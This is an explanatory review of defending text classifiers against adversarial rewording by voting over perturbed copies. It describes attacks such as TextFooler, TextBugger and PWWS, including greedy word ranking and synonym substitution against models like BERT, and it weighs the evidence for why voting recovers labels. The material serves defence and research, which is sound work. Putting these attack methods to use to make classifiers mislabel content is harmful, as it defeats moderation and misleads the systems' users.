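# Recovering the true label of adversarial text by majority vote over perturbed copies

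## Adversarial text and the problem of recovering its label

A text classifier assigns a piece of writing one label from a fixed list, such as positive or negative for a film review, or toxic or non-toxic for a comment. An adversarial text is one that an attacker has reworded slightly so that the classifier mislabels it, while a competent human reader would still give it its true label. Majority voting over perturbed copies defends against such texts. The defender makes many slightly altered copies of the incoming text, classifies each copy and returns the most common label. The method relies on the experimental observation that one more small change to an adversarial text, even a random one, often restores the true label.

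Most classifiers compute a probability for each possible label and output the most probable one. The probabilities sum to 1. Li, Ji and colleagues (2018), in *TextBugger*, give the example of ParallelDots, a commercial service whose sentiment tool returned separate values for positive, neutral and negative. Such values help an attacker a great deal. If changing a word lowers "negative" from 0.96 to 0.81, the label is still negative, but the attacker knows that the change helped.

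In symbols, a text $x_{adv}$ made from an original text $x$ is adversarial when

$$\arg\max_{c} P(c \mid x_{adv}) \neq y_{true} \quad \text{and} \quad \mathrm{Sim}(x, x_{adv}) \geq \epsilon$$

*Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples through Randomized Substitution and Vote* (Wang, Xiong and He, 2021) defines adversarial text by the inequality on the left, meaning that the most probable label $c$ is not the true label. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) also requires the condition on the right, that a similarity score between the two texts stay above a floor $\epsilon$.

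A similarity score only approximates what a reader would say, so Jin and colleagues also asked two native speakers to label a shuffled mix of film reviews and 100 adversarial versions of them. Their labels for the original and altered sentences agreed 92 percent of the time. Some of the remaining 8 percent is presumably the disagreement that any labelling task produces. The gap still matters because experiments on recovery normally treat the original text's label as the truth. If the rewording has changed how people read a sentence, a defence that returns the original label counts as successful even though a reader would now disagree with that label.

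### How attackers alter a text

The experiments on voting draw on three families of attack: character edits, synonym replacement and paraphrase by machine translation.

TextBugger, an attack by Li and colleagues, includes four character edits, which turn "foolish" into "f oolish" (an inserted space), "folish" (a deleted letter), "fooilsh" (two swapped letters) and "fo0lish" (a look-alike character). People can easily read these misspellings, but a classifier with a fixed dictionary gives every word outside it the same "unknown" representation, and so loses whatever "foolish" contributed to the prediction. However, a spell checker catches most of these edits.

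A spell checker cannot detect synonym replacement. TextBugger's fifth edit is of this kind. It replaces a word with one of its five nearest neighbours in a space of word vectors, which are lists of numbers that place words with similar uses close together. Words with similar uses can still differ in meaning, and Li and colleagues note that some vector spaces put "worst" next to "better". TextFooler, the attack of Jin and colleagues, therefore filters its candidates more heavily. It takes up to 50 neighbours from vectors built specially for finding synonyms, keeps those with the same part of speech, and discards any that change the meaning of the whole sentence too much, as measured by a separate sentence encoder.

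*Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency* (Ren, Deng and colleagues, 2019) presents PWWS, which replaces words with synonyms from WordNet, a large lexical database of English. It can also replace a name with another of the same type, such as one place with another. A dictionary synonym can be a poor one in context. In one of the paper's examples, changing "funny" to "laughable" made the classifier label a favourable review as negative, and a human reader might hesitate over that sentence too.

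Paraphrasing changes the whole sentence. In *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) translated English sentences into Portuguese and French and back, which yields paraphrases that may differ from the original in length and word order. They scored each paraphrase by its probability under the translation models, relative to the probability of getting the original sentence back unchanged. They used crowd workers' judgements to set the minimum score for a paraphrase to count as equivalent. Then they tried the paraphrases on the classifier until one changed its prediction, and called the results semantically equivalent adversaries, or SEAs. They wanted to find bugs in models, but later work on defence uses SEAs as an attack.

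### The greedy search

TextBugger, TextFooler and PWWS search for replacements in much the same way. The attacker ranks the words of the text by their influence on the classifier, replaces them one at a time from the top of the list, and stops as soon as the label flips. The search is greedy because it takes the best available replacement at each step and never revisits earlier choices. TextAttack, an open-source collection of attacks, implements PWWS using a general routine of this kind.

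A one-sentence film review from the experiments of Jin and colleagues reads, "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality." The classifier correctly labels it negative. The attacker can send texts to the classifier and see the probabilities it returns, but knows nothing about its inner workings. This is called the black-box setting.

The attacker ranks the words by deleting each one in turn and recording how far the probability of "negative" falls. TextFooler then skips function words such as "the", since replacing them would break the grammar. The attacker starts with the top-ranked word and tries every synonym that has passed the filters. If none of them flips the label, the attacker keeps the one that lowers the probability of "negative" the most and moves on to the next word. If several flip it, TextFooler picks the one that keeps the sentence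 closest in meaning to the original and stops.

TextFooler made the three replacements below in this review, but the probabilities and the order of the steps are invented to illustrate a typical run.

| Replacement | Probability of "negative" | Label |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.96 | negative |
| "contrived" becomes "engineered" | 0.81 | negative |
| "situations" becomes "circumstances" | 0.62 | negative |
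| "totally" becomes "fully" | 0.45 | positive |

*Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite* (Gupta, Blum and colleagues, 2023) describes such an attack as a chain of versions, each with a lower probability of the true label than the one before. Among the other attacks, TextBugger in the black-box setting ranks sentences before it ranks words. PWWS combines a word's influence with the damage its best synonym would do, so an influential word without a harmful synonym moves down the list. SEAs do not rank words individually, but they too stop at the first version that flips the label. Stopping there tends to leave the text only just past the decision boundary, the border in the space of inputs where the classifier's label changes, so a vote over perturbed copies may recover the true label.

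The search worked very well against the classifiers of its day. Jin and colleagues attacked a 110-million-parameter version of BERT, then a leading language model, on 1,000 test examples from each dataset. On short film reviews, BERT's accuracy fell from 86.0 to 11.5 percent, with about one word in six replaced and an average of 166 queries per review. Most of that drop came from the ranking, since accuracy fell only to 68.3 percent when they replaced the same proportion of words but chose them at random.

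### Rejecting, correcting or recovering

When a system flags a text as suspicious, the simplest response is to reject it. Dong, Wang and colleagues (2022) give several reasons not to in *Repairing Adversarial Texts through Perturbation*, and the best supported is false alarms. Their detector runs two different classifiers on a text and flags it if the labels disagree or the probabilities differ too much. They tested it on 3,642 adversarial texts and an equal number of normal ones. When the attacks targeted a convolutional network, the detector caught 82 percent of the adversarial texts on average, but 26 percent of the texts it flagged were normal.

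Those figures look better because the test used equal numbers of adversarial and normal texts. They imply that the detector flagged about 29 percent of all normal texts. If only one text in a hundred were adversarial, it would flag about 35 normal texts for each adversarial one it caught, and rejecting flagged texts would almost entirely affect people who had done nothing wrong.

Dong and colleagues add that some services can hardly reject suspicious text. They consider it a bad idea for a public platform such as Wikipedia or GitHub to refuse a contribution on suspicion alone, and would rather it suggest a small correction. They also warn that an attacker could bring down a system by flooding it with suspicious inputs. They do not test this claim, and the risk also applies to voting, because each suspicious text triggers many extra runs of the classifier. In one of their worked examples,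 with strict settings, the procedure made 627 attempts before it accepted a label.

A defender can instead correct the wording and classify the corrected text. For misspellings, a spelling corrector may be enough. For synonyms, Gupta and colleagues trained a language model to rewrite the text. Its training data paired each adversarial text, and each intermediate version produced during the attack, with the original sentence as the desired output. They also paired unaltered texts with themselves so that the model would learn not to change ordinary writing. On a standard set of film-review sentences, accuracy under attack was more than 4 points higher than with the best earlier defence. Accuracy on ordinary texts fell by 0.5 points, compared with 2.5 for that defence. Some of the defences they compared pool predictions over randomly altered copies, so correction is a serious alternative to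 voting. It needs a rewriter trained on examples of attacks, though the one they trained on film reviews also helped a classifier of news stories.

The remaining option is to recover the label and leave the wording alone. This is a more modest goal because it doesn't require working out which words the attacker changed or what they replaced. It also reduces the harm done by false alarms. When Dong and colleagues applied their voting procedure to 1,000 wrongly flagged news texts, it gave the correct label for 81 percent with one classifier and 85 percent with the other, whereas rejecting flagged texts would have discarded all 1,000. Their system falls between recovery and correction because it chooses the label by vote, then returns one of the altered copies with that label as a suggested repair.

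### The vote

Call each altered copy that the defender makes a variant, and the procedure that makes them the generator. A generator might replace random words with synonyms, mask some of them, or translate the text into another language and back; the defender can borrow the attacker's own tools. If the generator produces $N$ variants $x_1, \dots, x_N$ of the received text $x$, and $f$ is the classifier, the returned label is

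$$\hat{y}(x) = \arg\max_{c} \; \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[f(x_i) = c]$$

The bracket equals 1 when the classifier gives variant $x_i$ the label $c$ and 0 otherwise, so the fraction is the vote share of $c$. The method chooses the label with the largest vote share.

In the film review example, the defender receives the sentence containing "engineered circumstances" and "fully", which the classifier labels positive. The defender might make 20 variants, replacing "fully" with "wholly" in one, "engineered" with "artificial" in another, and so on. If the classifier labels 14 of them negative and 6 positive, the vote share of "negative" is 0.7 and the system returns "negative", the true label.

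Many experiments instead report the label-change rate, the fraction of variants whose label differs from that of the received text. With two labels, this equals the vote share of the other label, again 0.7 here. With more labels, it combines the votes for all the other labels, so it can be higher than the winning label's share. Suppose a classifier of news stories labels an adversarial text "science", and labels 8 of its 20 variants "business", 7 "science" and 5 "world". The label-change rate is 13 in 20, but the winning label, "business", has only 8 votes. A high label-change rate shows that the received label is unstable, but is of little use for deciding which label should replace it.

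Many systems replace a text's label only if a test, called a gate, rates the text as suspicious enough. Wang and colleagues describe such a system as a detector and a corrector. If the detector flags the text, the corrector supplies a new label; otherwise the classifier's label stands.

### Measuring success

Clean accuracy is the fraction of unattacked texts that a system labels correctly. A defence that lowers it gives ordinary users more wrong labels in order to protect against attackers, who may be rare. Recovery rate is the fraction of adversarial texts for which the system returns the true label. It differs from accuracy under attack, which also counts the texts that the attacker tried and failed to make the system mislabel.

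A recovery rate is hard to interpret without knowing whether it covers all adversarial texts or only those the detector flagged. A rate over flagged texts ignores every attack the detector missed. Dong and colleagues define their rate over all adversarial texts, but their published percentages fit the flagged texts only. In one test on news texts, the detector caught 88 percent of 149 adversarial paraphrases, or 131. The recovery rate they give for their best generator, 70.23 percent, corresponds to 92 of those 131. Over all 149 texts, the same 92 successes give a rate of 62 percent.

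The result also depends on what the attacker knew. In a static attack, the attacker runs the search against the undefended classifier, and the defence is applied only to the finished texts. In an adaptive attack, the attacker can query the classifier and its defence together and targets both. The greedy search needs little change, because the attacker can keep replacing words until the voted label flips.

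## Why a small change can undo an attack

Researchers have proposed three explanations for why one more small change often restores the true label. Attacks that stop as soon as the label flips leave the text close to the decision boundary, so a small change can move it back across. The attacker's replacements may mislead the classifier only in combination, so changing one of them spoils the effect of the rest. And the attacker picked each synonym because it was unusually harmful, so a random synonym will usually do less damage.

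All three can be true of the same text. But a vote succeeds only if more variants get the true label than any other label, and closeness to the boundary does not guarantee that.

### Attacks that stop just past the boundary

Most of the evidence about distance comes from images. An image is a list of pixel values, so researchers can measure exactly how far an attack has moved it and how far it must move to change label again. Text has no equally natural measure of distance.

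Cao and Gong (2017), in *Mitigating Evasion Attacks to Deep Neural Networks via Region-based Classification*, started with an image of a zero from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They ran three versions of an attack by Carlini and Wagner, which searches for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label. Each version made nine adversarial images, one for each label from 1 to 9. Cao and Gong then drew 10,000 random points around each of these 27 images, with each pixel differing from the image by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The classifier gave the true label, "0", to a majority of the points around most of the adversarial images, and to almost all of the points around the original image.

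One image of a zero is weak evidence for a general claim, but Cao and Gong then used this observation to build a vote, which they tested on 100 images from MNIST and 100 from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. DeepFool, an attack that moves an image toward the nearest wrong label, fooled the undefended classifier on all 200. A vote over 1,000 noisy copies of each adversarial image returned the true label for 66 percent of the MNIST images and 80 percent of the CIFAR-10 images.

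Cao and Gong's comparison of attacks also fits the boundary explanation. Two of the attacks are designed to change as few pixels as possible. On MNIST, Carlini and Wagner's version changed about 19 pixels on average, and an older attack, JSMA, changed about 72. Both always succeeded against the undefended classifier. Against the vote, Carlini and Wagner's attack produced the attacker's chosen label 19 percent of the time, and JSMA did so 53 percent of the time. An attack that makes smaller changes presumably leaves the image nearer the boundary, where noise can more easily undo it. Pushing adversarial images further past the boundary also helped the attacker, whose success rate on MNIST reached 64 percent when Cao and Gong doubled the changes.

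The most impressive image results are a poor guide to what a vote can do for text. They involve the two versions of Carlini and Wagner's attack that make faint changes across the whole picture, which obtained their chosen label against the MNIST vote at most 0.2 percent of the time. Synonym replacement has more in common with the few-pixel attacks, which withstood the vote best, because it changes only a few positions but changes them by a large amount.

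Morimoto, Morita and Ono (2026), in *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities*, exploit the boundary more directly by attacking the adversarial input a second time. They assume that a detector has already flagged the input, so its current label is wrong. They use the gradient to find the direction that most quickly lowers the classifier's confidence in that label, move the input in that direction until the label changes, and return the new label. The procedure doesn't need to know the true label in advance.

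Many attacks stop close to the boundary. On CIFAR-10, DeepFool moved the original images an average straight-line distance of 0.196 in pixel space. When Morimoto and colleagues used DeepFool again on the results, a move of 0.003, about a sixty-fifth as far, was enough to change the label back. They tested seven attacks on each of three image collections, with 1,000 adversarial images per combination, and recovered the true label for more than 90 percent of the images in each combination.

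They also had success with spoken commands but did not test text, and they list language as one extension for future work. The method would need some adaptation for text. A defender can change a pixel by a thousandth of its range, but the smallest change to a sentence is usually a different word or letter, which may move the text well past the nearest boundary.

A change that moves an input out of the wrong label's region may not move it into the true label's region. Morimoto and colleagues also tried attacks that aimed for a particular wrong label. When a crude one-step attack aimed for the classifier's fifth most probable label, re-attacking recovered only 12 to 17 percent of the images, depending on the collection. In some failures, a third label's region lay between the wrong label's region and the true one's, and the re-attack ended there. This can happen when classifying news into four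 categories, but not in most sentiment tasks, which have only two labels.

### Why closeness cannot win a vote

Unlike a re-attack, which moves the text in a calculated direction, a vote relies on random changes. The margin of a text is the classifier's score for the true label minus its highest score for any other label. The classifier labels a text correctly when the margin is positive, so an adversarial text has a negative margin. If the received text has margin $m$ and random editing changes the margin by $Z$, the classifier assigns the resulting variant the true label when $m + Z > 0$.

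Suppose that the boundary is flat near the text and that the noise is symmetric, so that a change of any given size is as likely to raise the margin as to lower it. For an adversarial text,

$$P(m + Z > 0) = P(Z > |m|) = P(Z < -|m|) \leq \tfrac{1}{2}$$

The two probabilities in the middle are equal by symmetry, and their outcomes cannot both occur, so neither probability can exceed one half. At most half of the text's variants can therefore be expected to return to the true label, however close the text is to the boundary.

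Suppose a text has a margin of −0.2 and the noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.4. (These numbers and those in the worked examples below are invented.) The true label's expected vote share is then 31 percent. Increasing the standard deviation to 2 raises the share to 46 percent, and further increases bring it closer to 50 percent but never above it.

Voting makes recovering the true label less likely in this case. A single variant has a 31 percent chance of receiving the true label, but with two possible labels, the true label has only about a 2 percent chance of winning a majority of 25 variants. Adding more variants lowers that chance further because each one is more likely to receive the wrong label.

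A majority vote is therefore reliable only if the boundary curves around the adversarial text, so that most of the surrounding space belongs to the true label, or if the random changes tend to raise the margin, moving the variants towards the true label.

There is good evidence that decision boundaries for images are curved. Morimoto and colleagues compared their method with an image version of Wang and colleagues' voting defence. The original defence replaces random words with synonyms, while the image version adds random noise and takes a vote over 25 copies. Morimoto and colleagues expected the vote to succeed about half the time near a flat boundary. With the best noise level for each dataset, it recovered the true labels of 99.9 percent of the images made by a Carlini and Wagner attack on MNIST, 82 percent on CIFAR-10 and 92 percent on ImageNet.

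One explanation is that the region with the wrong label juts into the region with the true label. In two dimensions, the wrong region could be a 60-degree wedge, with the adversarial point just inside its tip. If a circle around that point has a radius much larger than the point's distance from the tip, about five-sixths of the circle lies outside the wedge, so most random moves of that length would restore the true label.

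The size of the move also matters. On CIFAR-10, the same vote recovered the true label for 4 percent of the Carlini and Wagner images with very faint noise, 82 percent with noise a thousand times larger, and only 15 percent with noise ten times larger still. Faint noise does not move the copies out of the wedge, and heavy noise scatters them among other classes.

The noisy vote worked poorly against one of the seven attacks, LocalSearch, at every noise level. LocalSearch changes a few pixels at a time, keeps the version with the lowest probability for the original label, and stops when the label changes. Of the seven, it is the most similar to the greedy search used on text. The vote recovered at best 21 percent of its images on MNIST, 17 percent on CIFAR-10 and 42 percent on ImageNet. Re-attacking recovered at least 91 percent on all three, and moved the images only a small fraction as far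 as LocalSearch had. The images were therefore close to the decision boundary, but random noise rarely moved them across it to the original label.

A defender who replaces random words in a sentence will often remove some of the attacker's words, and so undo part of the attack. Noise spread over a whole image, by contrast, barely alters the few pixels that the attacker changed most. Replacing words can therefore produce a drift towards the true label even where the boundary is flat. If text behaved like images in this respect, majority voting would be close to useless against synonym attacks.

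### Breaking up a combination of words

Wang and colleagues attribute the effect to interactions between words. During a greedy search, the attacker chooses each replacement for its effect in a sentence that already contains the earlier ones. They argue that the replacements together mislead the classifier and random changes break up the combination.

To test this idea, they took 1,000 stories from AG's News, a dataset of short news texts in four categories. Their classifier, a convolutional network, had labelled all 1,000 correctly. They attacked the stories with TextFooler, then masked random words in the original and adversarial versions by replacing them with a marker for an unknown word. With 40 percent of the words masked, the classifier gave the true label to about half of the adversarial texts and to more than 90 percent of the originals. Replacing random words with synonyms worked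 better than masking, presumably because synonyms preserve more of the meaning.

Losing two words in five undid half of the attacks but hardly affected the ordinary stories. An adversarial text evidently depends more on particular words than an ordinary news story does, because the ordinary story has many clues to its subject.

This first test classified masked texts individually, so it does not yet show that voting works. A recovery rate of one half means that the true label's vote share averaged about one half across the adversarial texts, but the success of voting depends on how that share varies from text to text. If half of the texts had a share of 90 percent and the other half 10 percent, a vote would recover almost exactly the first half, which is no better than classifying single masked copies. If every text had a share of 55 percent, a vote over many masked copies would recover nearly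 all of them.

It also leaves open whether the words interact. Suppose an attacker replaced three words and the defender masks each word with probability 0.4. At least one of the three disappears in 78 percent of the masked copies, which would be the recovery rate if removing any one of them always restored the label. All three disappear in 6 percent, which would be the rate if the defender had to remove them all. The observed recovery rate of one half falls in between, which is unsurprising because masking also deletes unaltered words that supported the true label and does not bring back the words that the attacker removed.

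More importantly, the masking result would look much the same if the replacements did not interact. In the invented run of TextFooler on the film review, three replacements lowered the probability of "negative" by 0.15, 0.19 and 0.17, leaving it at 0.45. If these effects simply add up, undoing the weakest replacement would raise the probability to 0.60 and restore the label. The attack needs all three replacements only because the search stopped as soon as the label changed. Random masking does not test for interaction, which would require measuring the effect of each replacement alone and showing that together they lower the probability by more than the sum of those effects.

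*VoteTRANS* (Nguyen-Son, Hidano and colleagues, 2023) describes a PWWS attack on a news text about "a project to test wireless public transport", which a convolutional network had correctly labelled as science and technology. The attack tried replacing "test" with "run" and "tryout", and "wireless" with "tuner" and "radio", but the label didn't change. Only the final version, with "tryout" and "radiocommunication", made the network label the text as business. RoBERTa, a larger language model from the same family as BERT, labelled every version correctly.

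Only the last text fooled the network, partly because a greedy search stops at the first text that does, so the network must have given every earlier version the search kept the true label. The rejected synonyms are more informative, because they show that the text became adversarial with one particular synonym for "wireless" but not with two others.

Nguyen-Son and colleagues use the same text to illustrate their detector. Replacing "radiocommunication" with "radio" or "wireless" restored the network's correct label, even though "tryout" remained in the sentence. Replacing "project" with "plan" or "task" left the label at business. A small change therefore worked when it replaced the right word, and replacing one of the two attacked words was enough. The example does not include the sentence with "radiocommunication" but without "tryout", so "radiocommunication" alone may have been enough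 to flip the label.

They looked for a wider pattern in balanced samples of 500 original and adversarial texts, drawn from the news stories and from IMDB film reviews. They replaced one word at a time with its synonyms and recorded how often the label changed for the most sensitive word in each text. That rate was often higher for the adversarial texts. This supports the claim that adversarial labels are fragile and that much of the fragility can lie in a single word. They did not test whether the earlier steps of an attack were harmless, or whether the attacker's words depend on one another.

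### Replacing a harmful synonym with an ordinary one

If an attacker tries every candidate and keeps the most damaging one, a candidate drawn at random from the same list will do less damage on average.

Choosing the most damaging of many synonyms can lower the margin much more than a typical synonym would. If the synonyms' effects on the margin followed a bell curve, the worst of 10 would be about 1.5 standard deviations below the average, and the worst of 50 about 2.2. TextFooler starts from lists of up to 50 synonyms, so a list may contain one that misleads the classifier even if most are fairly harmless.

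The evidence for this explanation is indirect. When Wang and colleagues replaced random words in ordinary news texts with random synonyms, accuracy stayed high at every rate of replacement they tried. Random synonyms therefore do little harm on average, while the attacker's synonyms flipped the label. But the attacker also chose which words to replace and adapted each choice to the others, and this comparison cannot separate the effects of those two advantages from the effect of the synonyms themselves. A direct test would compare the attacker's synonyms with random ones in the same attacked positions.

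In practice, a replacement may also fail to undo the attack because the defender does not have the original word and must look for synonyms of the attacker's word. If the attacker changed "funny" to "laughable", the defender might draw "ridiculous" or "absurd", which are no less negative. The attacker's selection makes a milder replacement likely only if the defender's list resembles the attacker's or happens to contain the original word.

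When redrawing does help, it can turn a certain defeat into a comfortable majority. Return to the text with a margin of −0.2, and suppose that the attacker replaced three words. The defender redraws each word with a probability of 0.6, which is close to the rate that Wang and colleagues chose for news texts, and each redraw of an attacked word restores 0.4 of the margin on average. The mean margin of the variants is then

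$$-0.2 + 3 \times 0.6 \times 0.4 = +0.52$$

If the margins still have a standard deviation of 0.4, about 90 percent of the variants have the true label, compared with 31 percent without the drift. That calculation treats 0.4 as the total spread. If the 0.4 comes only from the other edits, the number of attacked words that happen to be redrawn adds further variation, and the share is slightly lower:

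| Attacked words redrawn | Fraction of variants | Mean margin | Share with the true label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6% | −0.2 | 31% |
| 1 | 29% | +0.2 | 69% |
| 2 | 43% | +0.6 | 93% |
| 3 | 22% | +1.0 | 99% |
| All variants | 100% | +0.52 | 84% |

With either figure, a vote over 25 variants would almost always return the true label. The calculation requires only that the attack stopped early and that the redraws repair more than they damage. It does not require a curved boundary or any interaction between the attacked words.

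The correct label quickly loses its majority when the drift is weak. In this example, each redraw must restore more than about 0.11 on average for the mean margin to become positive. If redraws restore 0.4 but the defender changes only one word in ten, the mean margin is −0.08 and a typical variant still has the wrong label. A generator that changes very few words may therefore leave the attack largely intact.

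Heavier editing makes unattacked texts harder to classify correctly, because the defender replaces words that supported the correct label. An ordinary text with a large margin can lose some of these words and keep its label, which fits the high accuracy on original news stories after random masking, but a borderline text may be misclassified.

### A changed label is not a restored majority

A large rise in the label-change rate does not show that a vote would succeed. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2018) provide a clear counterexample in *Detecting Adversarial Samples for Deep Neural Networks through Mutation Testing*. They borrowed mutation testing from software engineering, where testers make many small changes to a program and observe the effects. They made 1,000 mutations of each image, such as changing the lighting or blocking out a rectangle, and recorded the label-change rate.

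They drew 500 normal images from MNIST and attempted 500 adversarial ones with each of four attacks. They also measured images that the classifier mislabelled without any attack. The step size in the table controls the strength of the mutations.

| Step size | Normal images | Adversarial images, by attack | Mislabelled without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.13% | 4.9–10.4% | 3.7% |
| 5 | 3.0% | 13.2–20.6% | 10.3% |
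| 10 | 6.3% | 17.1–27.1% | 14.5% |

At the smallest step, adversarial images changed label roughly 40 to 80 times as often as normal ones. With a threshold just above the normal rate, the detector caught 436 of 450 adversarial images from the Carlini and Wagner attack and passed 96 percent of normal images.

A vote over the same mutations would usually fail to recover the true label. For another label to beat the label of the received image, more than half of the mutations must change label. This is true for any number of labels, because the winning label cannot have more votes than all the changed mutations together. If the average label-change rate is 10.4 percent, at most about 21 percent of the images can have a rate of one half or more, since a larger group would push the average above 10.4 percent. For the attack with the lowest rate, the limit is about 10 percent. The vote would therefore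 leave at least about four in five of these adversarial images with the wrong label.

Detection and voting also favour different step sizes. As the step grows from 1 to 10, the ratio of adversarial to normal rates falls to around three or four, which makes adversarial images harder to tell from normal ones. But the larger step makes a majority possible for more adversarial images. Cao and Gong obtained their majorities on the same collection of digits by allowing every pixel to change by up to 0.3. A system that uses one set of variants for both purposes has to compromise between sensitive detection and effective voting.

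Wang, Sun and colleagues suggest that adversarial images are unstable because they are sparse in the space around any image, so a random change to one will probably produce a correctly labelled image. This explanation can hold only for larger changes. In their own experiments with the smallest step on MNIST, at least 89 percent of the mutations kept the wrong label, so most of the images very close to an adversarial image were mislabelled too.

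The images that the classifier mislabelled without an attack were also unstable, and the detector caught 69 percent of them at the same threshold. A high label-change rate therefore suggests that the label is doubtful, whether or not anyone has tampered with the input. This helps a defender who wants correct labels, but it also means that a gate based on instability will flag many ordinary classifier errors.

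On CIFAR-10, the results were almost the reverse. At the smallest step, between 54 and 69 percent of the mutations of adversarial images changed label, depending on the attack, which is enough in principle for another label to win the vote. But mutations of normal images also changed label often, at a rate the researchers put at no more than about 24 percent, and detection suffered. Even at its most sensitive setting, the detector caught only 57 percent of the images made with the Carlini and Wagner attack.

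Even these higher rates do not guarantee that the true label would win, because it shares the changed votes with eight other labels. Suppose half of the changed mutations carry the true label. If 69 percent of mutations change the label, the true label receives 34.5 percent of the votes and narrowly beats the received label, which keeps 31 percent. If only 54 percent change it, the true label receives 27 percent and loses to the received label, which keeps 46 percent.

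## Which small changes restore the label, and how often

A generator must change the words that mislead the classifier and leave enough of the others for the classifier to predict the true label. Replacing words, translating the text and deleting parts of it can all do this, but they differ in how much compute they need and what they damage.

### Replacing words with synonyms

The simplest generator picks words at random and replaces each with a synonym. Dong and colleagues changed at most four words per variant, to keep the meaning close to the original, and took the synonyms from each word's nearest neighbours in a space of word vectors. With ten synonyms per word, replacing the same four words can still produce 10,000 variants.

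Their second generator, guided replacement, targets the words over which two classifiers trained for the same task disagree. If the first classifier gives label $i$ the probability $p_i$ and the second gives it $q_i$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far apart they are:

$$D = \sum_i p_i \ln \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

$D$ is zero when the probabilities match exactly. One adversarial version of a favourable film review misled both classifiers, which assigned probabilities of 0.97 and 0.68 to the label "negative". $D$ is therefore 0.26, well above the detector's threshold of 0.11.

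To choose the words, the generator computes $D$ for each sentence $s$ and starts with the highest. It then deletes each word $w$ in turn and ranks the words by how much $D$ falls:

$$\text{importance}(w) = D(s) - D(s \setminus w)$$

This is TextBugger's search with a different target. It rests on the assumption that ordinary words lead both classifiers to the same answer, so a word that makes them disagree is probably the attacker's. The search misses words that mislead both classifiers equally, and such words may be common. When Dong and colleagues used TextBugger against one of their two news classifiers, 41 to 54 percent of the adversarial texts also fooled the other.

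The table shows one variant of the film review from each generator, including back-translation, which sends the text through another language.

| Generator | Text |
|---|---|
| None (the received text) | "a delightful childish trifle that can bring laughter and a smile" |
| Random replacement | "a charming silly trifles that can bring laughter and another smile" |
| Guided replacement | "a delightful childlike trifling that can bring laughter and a smile" |
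| Back-translation through Hungarian | "A delightful childish little thing that can bring laughter and smiles" |

Both kinds of synonym replacement keep the length and word order but damage the grammar. One of the four changes in random replacement turned "a" into "another", which is unlikely to affect the label.

### Translating the text and back

For back-translation, Dong and colleagues used an online translation service and 25 languages. Translating through one language gives 25 variants, and translating through two in succession gives up to 625 more. That is far fewer variants than synonyms provide, but each one can change the whole sentence, including its length and structure.

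Back-translation can remove an attacker's word without locating it, because translation software tends to return common wording and attackers often choose rare words. *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (Hauser, Meng and colleagues, 2021) reports that, for news texts, the median word replaced by TextFooler occurred 736 times in the classifier's training data, while the median replacement occurred 18 times. A classifier has had little chance to learn what a rare word implies, so a more common equivalent may be enough to restore the label. That would help explain why back-translation works, although none of these experiments tested it directly.

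Translation errors are the main risk of back-translation, and Dong and colleagues warn that worse translation software might require more variants. Back-translation was also their slowest generator. On one workstation, it took an average of 1.44 seconds per variant, compared with 0.55 seconds for random replacement and 0.09 seconds for guided replacement. Oddly, random replacement took longer than guided replacement, which has to run two classifiers to rank the words. Dong and colleagues note that the time needed to find synonyms depends on how their software is configured, so these times may not carry over to other programs.

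*Reformulation is All You Need* (2025) gives a language model a prompt to translate each sentence into another language and back, without adding anything or losing key details. This method and two other ways of rewriting the text did substantially better than Gupta and colleagues' trained rewriter against four attacks, including PWWS, TextBugger and TextFooler. The prompt produces one new version of each sentence, so the comparison supports back-translation as a repair but does not show how well a vote over many translations would work.

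### Masking words and sampling parts of the text

Masking random words needs no dictionary or translation software, keeps the remaining words in order, suits mathematical proof, and takes little computation beyond running the classifier. But it also removes words that supported the true label.

Hauser and colleagues compared masking with synonym replacement on BERT. They used news texts and Yelp reviews that TextFooler, PWWS or BERT-Attack had altered. BERT-Attack takes its replacements from a language model's guesses at a hidden word. The recovery rates below are averages over the three attacks and count every text that fooled the classifier. The synonym figures combine eight variants per text.

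| Change to each variant | News: clean accuracy | News: recovery rate | Yelp: clean accuracy | Yelp: recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of words masked | 93.6% | 63% | 95.2% | 59% |
| 10% masked | 92.1% | 63% | 94.0% | 61% |
| 20% masked | 87.3% | 57% | 90.5% | 61% |
| 30% masked | 76.3% | 50% | 86.9% | 59% |
| 40% replaced with synonyms | 93.8% | 83% | 96.6% | 77% |

Masking more words hardly helped and did considerable harm. Synonym replacement changed eight times as many words as the lightest masking, yet it recovered more labels and kept clean accuracy slightly higher.

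The comparison favours synonyms, though, because Hauser and colleagues had trained this classifier further on texts with replaced words but not on texts with masks. When they applied the same 40 percent replacement to a classifier without the extra training, clean accuracy fell from 94.6 to 87.9 percent on news and from 97.3 to 94.5 percent on Yelp.

A defender can also discard most of the text. In *Don't sweat the small stuff, classify the rest*, Rusert and Srinivasan (2022) classified 100 random samples of each text, each containing 30 percent of its words, and took a majority vote on the label. On IMDB film reviews, the TextFooler attack had cut the accuracy of three classifiers to 1 percent or less. The vote raised it to 66 percent for an LSTM (a network that reads a text word by word), 70 percent for a convolutional network and 74 percent for BERT. For the LSTM, samples of 20 to 40 percent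 of the words worked best, and accuracy dropped sharply once they contained 60 percent or more.

Sampling whole sentences instead of words preserves grammar. Accuracy rose to 78 percent for BERT, which uses a word's context, but fell to 61 percent for the LSTM and 55 percent for the convolutional network. On news texts, which averaged 43 words, accuracy was 13 to 30 percent with sentence sampling and 61 to 77 percent with word sampling. A text of two or three sentences yields few different samples, and classifying the same ones repeatedly adds no information.

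Rusert and Srinivasan chose small samples to reduce the chance of including the attacker's words, but a small sample is likely to avoid them all only when the attacker has changed very few. They found that attacks altered about 10 percent of the words, which would be 21 words in a typical IMDB review of 215. Nearly every 30 percent sample would include at least one of those words, since the chance of missing all 21 is about $0.7^{21}$, or less than one in a thousand.

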